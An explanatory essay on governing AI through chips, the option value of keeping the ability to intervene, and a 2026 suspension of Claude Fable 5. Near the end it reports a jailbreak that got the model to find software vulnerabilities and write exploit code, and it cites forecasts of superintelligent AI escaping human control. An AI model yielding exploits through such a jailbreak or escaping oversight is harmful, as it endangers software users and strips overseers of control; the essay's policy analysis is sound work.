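# Controlling AI chips and keeping the ability to intervene in AI development

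## What is AI compute, and why is it easier to control than code or data?

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. For the most capable systems, nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Developers need tens of thousands of these chips. Few companies can make them, and even buyers with billions to spend have waited months or years for large orders. For these reasons, some researchers and governments have come to see controlling chips as a way to influence AI as a whole, somewhat as nuclear inspectors track uranium to monitor nuclear programmes.

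The first claim is that chips are a workable point of control, because whoever can find, count and withhold them can influence who trains and runs advanced AI. The second is that steps which destroy the ability to intervene deserve special caution, because they cannot be undone if they go badly. Publishing the file that makes up a powerful model is the standard example. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, but they are connected, since control of chips is most useful while a dangerous system still depends on chips that somebody can reach.

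*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through chips. Its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and they note that not all of them endorse every claim. Much of what follows tests their argument against more recent figures.

### From chips to a model

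A modern AI model is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer runs data through the network, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it requires, measured in FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, measured in FLOP/s. People often confuse the two because the units look alike.

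Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many answers. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

Developers spend so much on training because doing so has produced better models so far. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls steadily as its compute, data and size grow. These laws do not always predict when a model will master a particular task, but they have been reliable enough to justify very large investments. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, while computing power per dollar has doubled only roughly every two years. Most of the growth therefore came from buying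 more chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

No single chip can finish a run of this kind in a useful time, so developers use very fast networking to link thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine. They house the cluster in a data centre, a building equipped to power and cool it.

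Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who has this file and enough chips can run the model. A large model may need a few dozen chips, and a small one far fewer. If the model is hosted, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights and users send requests over a network, so the developer can alter the model, refuse a customer or turn it off. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download the weights, and the developer has no such control over the copies, which are on other people's machines, mostly in places the developer doesn't know.

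### Where someone could step in

Between raw silicon and a model at work there are at least seven places to intervene:

- At the chip factory, the manufacturer or its government can limit how many advanced chips exist and for whom.
- At the sale, the seller can turn a buyer away, or a government can demand a licence first, as American export controls do.
- At the data centre, inspectors can count chips, and the authorities can refuse a building permit or cut the power.
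- Through the cloud account, a company that rents out chips can check who its customer is, cap the usage or close the account.
- In the chip itself, a built-in feature could report or limit what the chip does.
- At the hosted service, the developer can block a user, remove a capability or shut the model down.
- With the weights, the developer can decide whether to publish the file, and how hard to guard it against thieves.

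Controls that act earlier are less precise. Refusing to make or sell chips takes effect long before anyone knows what a model can do, and it affects harmless users as well as dangerous ones. A hosted service can block a single customer at a particular time, but this works only while no copy of the model has left the developer's control.

In most industries, rules on the product and how people use it are enough. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules for AI too, but think them insufficient against the worst risks, for two reasons. First, a single copy of a model needs so little compute that a regulator could hardly find every computer running one, especially if the model has been stolen or published. Second, some harms spread beyond the place where the model is used. A pathogen that a model helped to design can spread, as a design or as a disease, even if the original use was small. A model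 that its developer runs only inside the company could also do damage there, with access to private code and perhaps to its own weights. If this is right, someone has to watch the development of such models, and the practical way is to watch what goes into them.

### Four properties of compute

What goes in is data, algorithms and compute, plus the skilled people who combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute differs from the rest in that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate each input, and the finished model, on all four:

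| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are fairly concrete.

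Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, give off a lot of heat, use a lot of electricity, and need permits and grid connections. By contrast, a dataset fits on a stack of drives, and an algorithm fits in a paper or in the head of an engineer who changes jobs. However, a determined state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is being used for, since most large ones do many kinds of ordinary computing. Even specialised chips have many uses, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day.

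Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are also rivalrous, because while one person's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. Data and algorithms have neither property once they are public, since anyone can copy them for free without taking the original away. In the 1970s, the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Private data is somewhat easier to control because its owner can decline to share it, which is presumably why its excludability is rated "medium".

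Analysts can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their specifications. Talent has no comparable measure, since citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. But the figure for compute is still only a proxy. Chips can perform well below their specifications, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns, and the compute that went into a model is a rough guide to its capabilities and a rougher one to how dangerous it is.

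Turning an idea into a frontier AI model takes a building full of chips, which is about as countable as anything in arms control. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made the contrary case in 2023, arguing that nuclear weapons are physical and countable, whereas the major advances in AI happen in people's minds, where no inspector can see them. This seems correct as a description of algorithms, but it leaves out the chips needed to build a frontier model.

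Sastry and colleagues suggest that AI chips could play the role of uranium, and training the role of enrichment, the long, expensive process that makes uranium dangerous and that inspectors know how to monitor. Chips look easier to control than nuclear goods because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips look harder to detect because they give off no radiation that a border guard could pick up. Model weights also make control harder. A bomb design is usually not much use without fissile material, whereas a moderately skilled person who downloads a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training.

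### Who makes and owns the chips

The chain begins with design. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the computing capacity that the five main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google followed with 976,000 H100-equivalents, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei with 132,000. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, Google with help from Broadcom and Amazon's Annapurna Labs with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

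Most of these designs go to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those figures cover chips of every kind, including the ones that manage a phone's battery. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips has been even higher, at around 90% of contract production in 2020. Zeng (2026), of the market-research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have a 44% share this year, but of a far more broadly defined industry.

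TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. That technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a rival would need much of the same time and money.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix held 50% of the market for this memory in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung held 33%, according to Counterpoint Research analysis cited by SamMobile (2026). TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, which is another bottleneck. The company has raised its target for the main packaging process, CoWoS, to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng.

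A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also took 67% of corporate spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on those five companies for compute, Epoch AI notes, which is why cloud accounts are one of the places to intervene.

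So a government that wanted to restrict the supply of advanced chips would need the cooperation of perhaps half a dozen companies, based in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. This concentration is unusual and may not last. Intel and Samsung both had products on the market from the newest, "2-nanometre" generation of chips before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that the Chinese firm CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary memory in a year. Neither development removes the bottleneck for AI chips, since a 2-nanometre phone processor is not an AI accelerator and ordinary memory is not the high-bandwidth kind, but both show that capable competitors are close to loosening it.

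### How many chips does a large run take?

The size of the largest training runs helps in judging how detectable they are. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that threshold in early 2024. The largest known run in Epoch AI's figures is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

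Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that the developer gets 35% of the peak, and that the run lasts 90 days. The number of chips is then the size of the run divided by what one chip gets through in that time:

chips = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

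Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so one chip completes 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6, or about 2.7 × 10^21, operations in that time. Completing 10^26 operations requires about 37,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site draws about 51 megawatts.

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip includes power for servers, networking and cooling as well as the chip itself. An eight-chip Nvidia server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, before counting cooling and the wider network. Epoch AI's cruder rule is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at about 0.7 kilowatts, so this rule gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which roughly agrees with the estimate based on the server.

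The other assumptions matter more. At 30% utilisation, the figure Sastry and colleagues use, the run needs about 43,000 chips and 60 megawatts. If the developer can wait a year, it needs only 9,000 chips and 13 megawatts, though by then the model may no longer be near the frontier. Each newer chip does more work, and better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability.

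A 51-megawatt site would be hard to hide. It would continuously draw about 6% of the city of San Diego's average electricity use. It would need a large grid connection or its own generators, plus cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors in plain view. Somebody would have had to buy the 37,000 chips from one of a handful of sellers. Renting them would leave a trail too, because the run takes about 79 million chip-hours, which would cost about $440 million at the cloud price of about $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024.

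A government that can read utility records, customs declarations and chipmakers' order books would probably notice all this on its own territory, but an outsider might not. Epoch AI finds data centres through news, company announcements, satellite images and permits, and its list concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 megawatts or more. The site in the example is half that size, and Epoch AI says smaller sites are harder to find.

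It is small by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures are estimates, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

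Growth on this scale means that a developer could hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP among much legitimate work in a well-known data center, without needing a secret building. New Carlisle has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s. The example run would use about a twentieth of that capacity for 90 days, or all of it for less than five days.

Counting chips has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, and 37,000 is about one in 400 of those. A register that was 99% complete would still miss enough chips for several such runs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can rule out covert, dangerous development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else. Large clusters are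 hard to hide, which helps a lot with accounting for chips but little with verifying what they are doing.

### Three uses in policy, and the authors' cautions

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses of compute in policy into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Governments can require cloud companies and developers to report very large computing jobs, or keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards. Some information about how chips are used is available without reading anyone's data. For example, a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. But the reports would make the regulator a very attractive target for spies, because it would know the state of every frontier project.

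Allocation means influencing who gets compute. A government can give compute to universities or to projects that defend against cyberattacks and disease, and it can deny compute to rivals. Denial is a blunt tool. It requires knowing in advance who will do harm, and it gives those who are cut off a strong reason to build their own supply chain. If they succeed, the government can no longer control their access to compute.

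Enforcement means stopping violations or punishing them. A cloud company could cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which needs no new technology. More exotic proposals include chips that can link up with only a set number of other chips, chips that stop working when a digital licence expires, and training runs that start only after several parties have approved them cryptographically. The paper calls these proposals highly speculative and says that nobody has shown them to be feasible or robust. It also warns that any hacker or government that gained control of a remote off switch for chips could misuse it.

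The paper also lists many general worries about controlling compute. Monitoring could erode privacy, and central control over an essential resource could entrench incumbents or help an authoritarian state. Compute rules also miss some dangers, because a narrow model can be powerful without using much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a thousandth of the compute used for the run in the example. A model that took a similar amount of compute to train and helped its users design pathogens would fall below any threshold set for general-purpose systems.

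The paper therefore recommends narrow controls. They should exclude consumer hardware, which would reduce coverage only slightly. By the paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Inspectors should learn as little as possible, ideally only whether a computation complied. Regulators should review their thresholds at least once a year, under laws that allow judicial review and protect whistle-blowers. Because compute controls apply before anyone has done any harm, the paper recommends reserving them for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and leaving the rest to fines and liability.

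## What is it worth to keep the ability to intervene?

Keeping the ability to intervene usually means giving something up. A developer that hosts a model instead of publishing its weights loses whatever outsiders would have built with them, and a government that tracks chips has to pay for registers and inspectors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people learn later and whether they can still act on it. Economists developed the basic theory in the 1970s, in work on forests and roads.

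### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that in some important situations, uncertainty about environmental damage weakens the case for a project such as clearing land, even if the best estimate of the damage stays the same. A landowner who leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but can't bring it back after clearing it.

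The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example about a forest that may contain something very valuable, such as useful genetic material. If the owner leaves the forest standing for now and then keeps it for good, the total benefit is 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If the owner clears it later instead, the total is 140 in either case.

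Suppose the two cases are equally likely. A firm plan to keep the forest is then worth 190 on average, and a firm plan to clear it later is worth 140. But an owner who waits to find out will keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, which is worth 230 on average. The extra 40 is the option value. If K is the later payoff from keeping the forest and C the later payoff from clearing it, the general formula is:

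option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is what the owner gets on average by choosing after learning the facts, and the right-hand term is the best average the owner can get by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the facts can ignore them and follow the original plan.

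Waiting isn't always right, though. If clearing the forest at once were worth 200, that would be more than the firm plan to keep it (190) but less than waiting (230). If it were worth 250, the owner should clear the forest at once, because waiting is worth less even with option value included.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result the same year, using a plan for a ring road through public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner cares only about the average outcome. Using averages this way is common, and Fisher later admitted to doing it himself.

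Option value exists only if at least one of the choices is irreversible or very hard to undo. The uncertainty also has to shrink, because there is no reason to wait if nobody will ever learn whether the forest is valuable. And whoever learns the answer has to be able to act on it.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the landowner does. This is only partly true of AI. Developers learn a good deal about a model from the people who use it, and would learn much less if they didn't release it. So for AI the theory favours choices that let people learn and still change course, which sometimes means releasing a model to a limited group rather than waiting.

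Release decisions also come in degrees, from a handful of testers to the whole world. Economists have disputed since 1980 whether the result still holds when the choice isn't all-or-nothing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it mostly does, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance.

The size of option value in practice is much less clear. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and found that the cost of committing now, without another year to learn,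 came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. The survey was small, but the gap between the two results suggests that option value should be estimated case by case.

### Waiting to invest

Firms face the same problem when they build factories. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out a theory of when a firm should make an investment it can't reverse.

In the simplest version of their model, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the factory's expected earnings are worth $2,200 today, so building it now makes an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. It then has a 50% chance of making $1,700 and a 50% chance of making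 nothing, which is worth about $773 today. Waiting loses the firm a year of sales but raises its expected profit by $173.

A firm can be right to turn down a profitable investment if it can make the same investment later. Dixit and Pindyck treat losing the option to wait as part of the cost of investing.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the forest model and the factory model are formally the same. In both, postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn something by waiting, and that information is valuable only because the decision-maker can still choose. Similarly, an AI regulator needs both information about training runs, including what they are for, and the power to stop them.

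### Collingridge's dilemma

In both models, the person deciding can act as easily in the second period as in the first. With new technologies, acting later is often harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

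One reason is entrenchment. People build businesses, habits and other technologies around a new technology, and those who depend on it resist changes to it. Competition can make this worse, since firms or countries racing to improve one technology have little time to explore others.

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that Collingridge wanted people to favour decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply, and to keep alternatives available, rather than try to get better at prediction. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have the last three of these, though companies build them quickly. Their size and expense make them easy to find, but also give their owners a strong reason to keep them running.

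*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of cases, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but that societies have often coped with it better than the dilemma suggests. For example, they cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power had risks that were hard to calculate, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The article acknowledges that catching up later works only if the damage is gradual and reversible. It also lists AI among the technologies that are especially hard to control, because the term covers so many different activities that rules easily miss their target.

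### A worked example

The decision to publish a model's weights fits this theory fairly well. The numbers below are invented and serve only to show which quantities matter.

Suppose a new model is harmless with probability 0.9 and dangerous with probability 0.1, and nobody can tell which before release. If the developer publishes the weights, the result is +10 if the model is harmless and −60 if it is dangerous. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so publishing them looks worthwhile.

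If the developer hosts the model instead, a harmless model yields only +8, because fewer people can study and adapt it. If the model proves dangerous, the developer tries to withdraw it. A successful withdrawal limits the loss to 5, and a failed one costs the full 60. If withdrawal works with probability q, the expected value of hosting is:

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × [5q + 60(1 − q)] = 1.2 + 5.5q

The term 5.5q is the value of being able to withdraw the model. To keep that ability, the developer gives up an average benefit of 1.8 by hosting a model that might well have been harmless. Hosting is therefore better than open release only when q exceeds 1.8/5.5, or about 0.33.

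Getting q above a third is harder than it may sound, because q covers more than turning off a server. Someone has to notice the danger in time, decide to act, and then succeed. If each of these steps works 70% of the time, q is about 0.34, and hosting is only slightly better. If each works 90% of the time, q is about 0.73.

False alarms also reduce the value of hosting. Suppose q is 0.9 and wrongly withdrawing a harmless model eliminates its whole benefit of 8. Hosting still beats open release unless the developer wrongly withdraws more than about 44% of harmless models, so the developer can be quite quick to withdraw models.

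If someone else will release an equal model anyway, q is effectively zero, because withdrawing one model leaves the other in circulation. Hosting is then worth 1.2 and open release is worth 3. But a developer can rarely be sure that someone else will. If withdrawal would otherwise work 90% of the time, hosting is worth more than open release as long as the chance of such a release is below about 64%.

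The result depends heavily on how likely the model is to be dangerous. In the table below, withholding the model entirely has a value of zero.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of open release | Value of hosting if withdrawal always works | q at which hosting matches open release | q at which hosting matches keeping the model back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3 | 7.9 | None is high enough | Better at any q |
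| 5% | 6.5 | 7.4 | 0.69 | Better at any q |
| 10% | 3 | 6.7 | 0.33 | Better at any q |
| 20% | −4 | 5.4 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 50% | −25 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Hosting isn't worthwhile at 1%, even if withdrawal never fails. At 20%, open release is a bad idea, and the developer should compare hosting with no release at all. A withdrawal system that works 40% of the time would make hosting better than open release but still worse than no release.

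People who agree about option value can still disagree about what to do with a particular model because they disagree about how likely it is to be dangerous. Nobody has a good way of estimating that likelihood for a new kind of system. The OECD chapter suggests that waiting can still help when the probabilities are unknown, if people learn something about them in the meantime.

### Where the argument weakens

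In the example, hosting is fully reversible, but caution can also do permanent harm. The OECD points out that a government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't get back, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible. Similarly, patients may die while a useful model is unavailable, and a company or country that gives up a lead may never recover it. Suppose hosting a harmless model yields 5 rather than 8 because the developer loses ground to competitors. Withdrawal then has to work more than 82% of the time for hosting to be the better choice.

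Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has developed this objection furthest. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tell regulators to act against a possible harm even without good evidence of it. He argued that precautions carry risks too, so applying the principle consistently would mean forbidding the precautions as well. A rule against publishing model weights, for instance, might slow researchers who look for flaws in models.

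Sunstein nonetheless accepts a narrower principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay for an option to prevent it later. How much they should pay depends on what the option costs and what they stand to lose. He also pointed out that every death is irreversible, but so is every hour spent on one thing instead of another, so irreversibility can't by itself justify a large expense. The loss has to be serious, and regulators have to consider irreversible losses from regulating as well as from not regulating.

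This seems right, and it means that supporters of open release can't dismiss the permanence of publication by pointing out that everything is permanent in some sense. Supporters of control also have to count what the world loses while a model stays restricted, even if the restriction could be lifted later.

Controls on AI may themselves be hard to remove. An inspectorate acquires staff, a budget and people who depend on its decisions, and so becomes entrenched, as Collingridge said technologies do. A feature built into every new chip would stay in those chips even if voters later changed their minds. The argument for keeping options open therefore applies to the controls too, and it supports laws that expire unless a legislature renews them.

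The ability to intervene is also worth little if nobody dares to use it. If a developer could detect and withdraw every dangerous model, but would withdraw only 30% of them, q would be 0.3. With the original numbers, that developer would do better to publish the weights.

This gets worse over time, because once hospitals and banks rely on a model, withdrawing it does damage of its own. If that raises the loss from a successful withdrawal from 5 to 25, the required q rises from 0.33 to 0.51, while the people in charge become more reluctant to act. A developer who wants to rely on withdrawal would therefore do well to settle who decides, and on what evidence, before many customers depend on the model.

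### Preparing to halt, or halting now

The same question arises for AI development as a whole. Governments could build the means to halt dangerous training and decide later whether to use them, or they could halt such training as soon as they can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, is connected to both positions.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the research agenda of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, propose to begin with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. They expect superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it soon, to escape human control by default and probably cause human extinction, and they want an international halt eventually. But they think people who reject this forecast should still want humanity to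 be able to stop, because the monitoring an Off Switch needs would also help against terrorism and other national security threats.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four possible futures. It rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low in the future with an Off Switch and a halt, but rates the risk that the world becomes stuck with a bad regime as middling. It also lists slower benefits from AI among that future's drawbacks.

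*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban large training runs outright. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. One of its notes advises governments against smaller steps that leave research running but keep open the option to shut it down, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The note adds that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for such steps anyway, in case they are helpful.

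In the theory's terms, the note claims that uncertainty will not shrink soon enough. If no clear warning comes before the point of no return, the option to halt later will expire unused. The last column of the table gives a rough guide to what follows if we treat hosting as carrying on with a switch ready, and keeping the model back as halting. Someone who puts the danger at 50% should carry on only if the switch would work more than about 95% of the time. Someone who puts it at 10% should carry on however unreliable the switch is, but would still gain from a more reliable one.

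A halt arguably has option value too, since governments can lift a halt but can't undo the creation of a system that has escaped their control. There is some precedent for this in the 1970s, when biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the dangers, and then resumed work under tighter safety rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a possible success but says the scientists may have been lucky. They were also a small community dependent on public money, and they expected to resume fairly soon. Barnett and Scher think that a halt on AI might have to last for decades, which would give the institutions enforcing it time to become entrenched.

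The two positions are closer in practice than they seem. A government must hire inspectors and locate the chips before it can enforce a halt, so halting requires much of the same preparation. They differ on whether the most advanced training should continue in the meantime. Letting it continue makes it easier to win over people who would refuse an immediate halt. It also lets governments feel that they have dealt with the problem when they have only gained the ability to impose a halt, and developers may build a dangerous system before anyone agrees to use that ability.

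Barnett and Scher express about as much worry as the treaty does, so on the arithmetic above they should also want to stop now. They argue for preparing first because there may be no political consensus for a halt today, and they want the means for a halt to be in place if consensus forms.

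## Can a model running on its developer's servers be switched off?

A developer that hosts a model can cut off every user within hours. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in June 2026 when the United States government ordered it to. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The suspension is also the best real test so far of whether withdrawal works. In the worked example above, withdrawal depended on noticing a danger, deciding to act and then succeeding.

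### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend software.

By Friday, officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of that day. An administration official said the government started early and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The models stayed up past the deadline.

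The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

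American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone. Its other models kept running. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) describes a software developer's script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m. Eastern Time, and the next request failed at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

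On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

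### Why officials wanted the model withdrawn

Lutnick didn't explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic later published its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards don't block them. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

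David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models could find them too. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration.

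If Anthropic is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model, as in the worked example where an equal model is available elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), officials heard this argument at the time and rejected it because they believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also tested only the examples in Amazon's report, and someone might have used the same technique to get more harmful output from Fable 5 than Amazon did.

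Anthropic had a strong financial reason to play the problem down, because it had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. But it published test results, and the government's case is much harder to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes it made in June, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence supports Anthropic's position better than the government's, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

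In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected mainly that the directive was disproportionate. It argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

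The eventual fix was much narrower than a shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. By Anthropic's figures, it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But developing and checking the fix took a little over two weeks, so if the danger had been as grave as Sacks said, there would have been a reasonable case for keeping Fable 5 offline in the meantime.

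### Is using a hosted model an export?

American export law applies to goods and technology sent abroad. It also applies to the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, known as a "deemed export". It is disputed whether either rule covers a person who types a question to a model and reads the answer.

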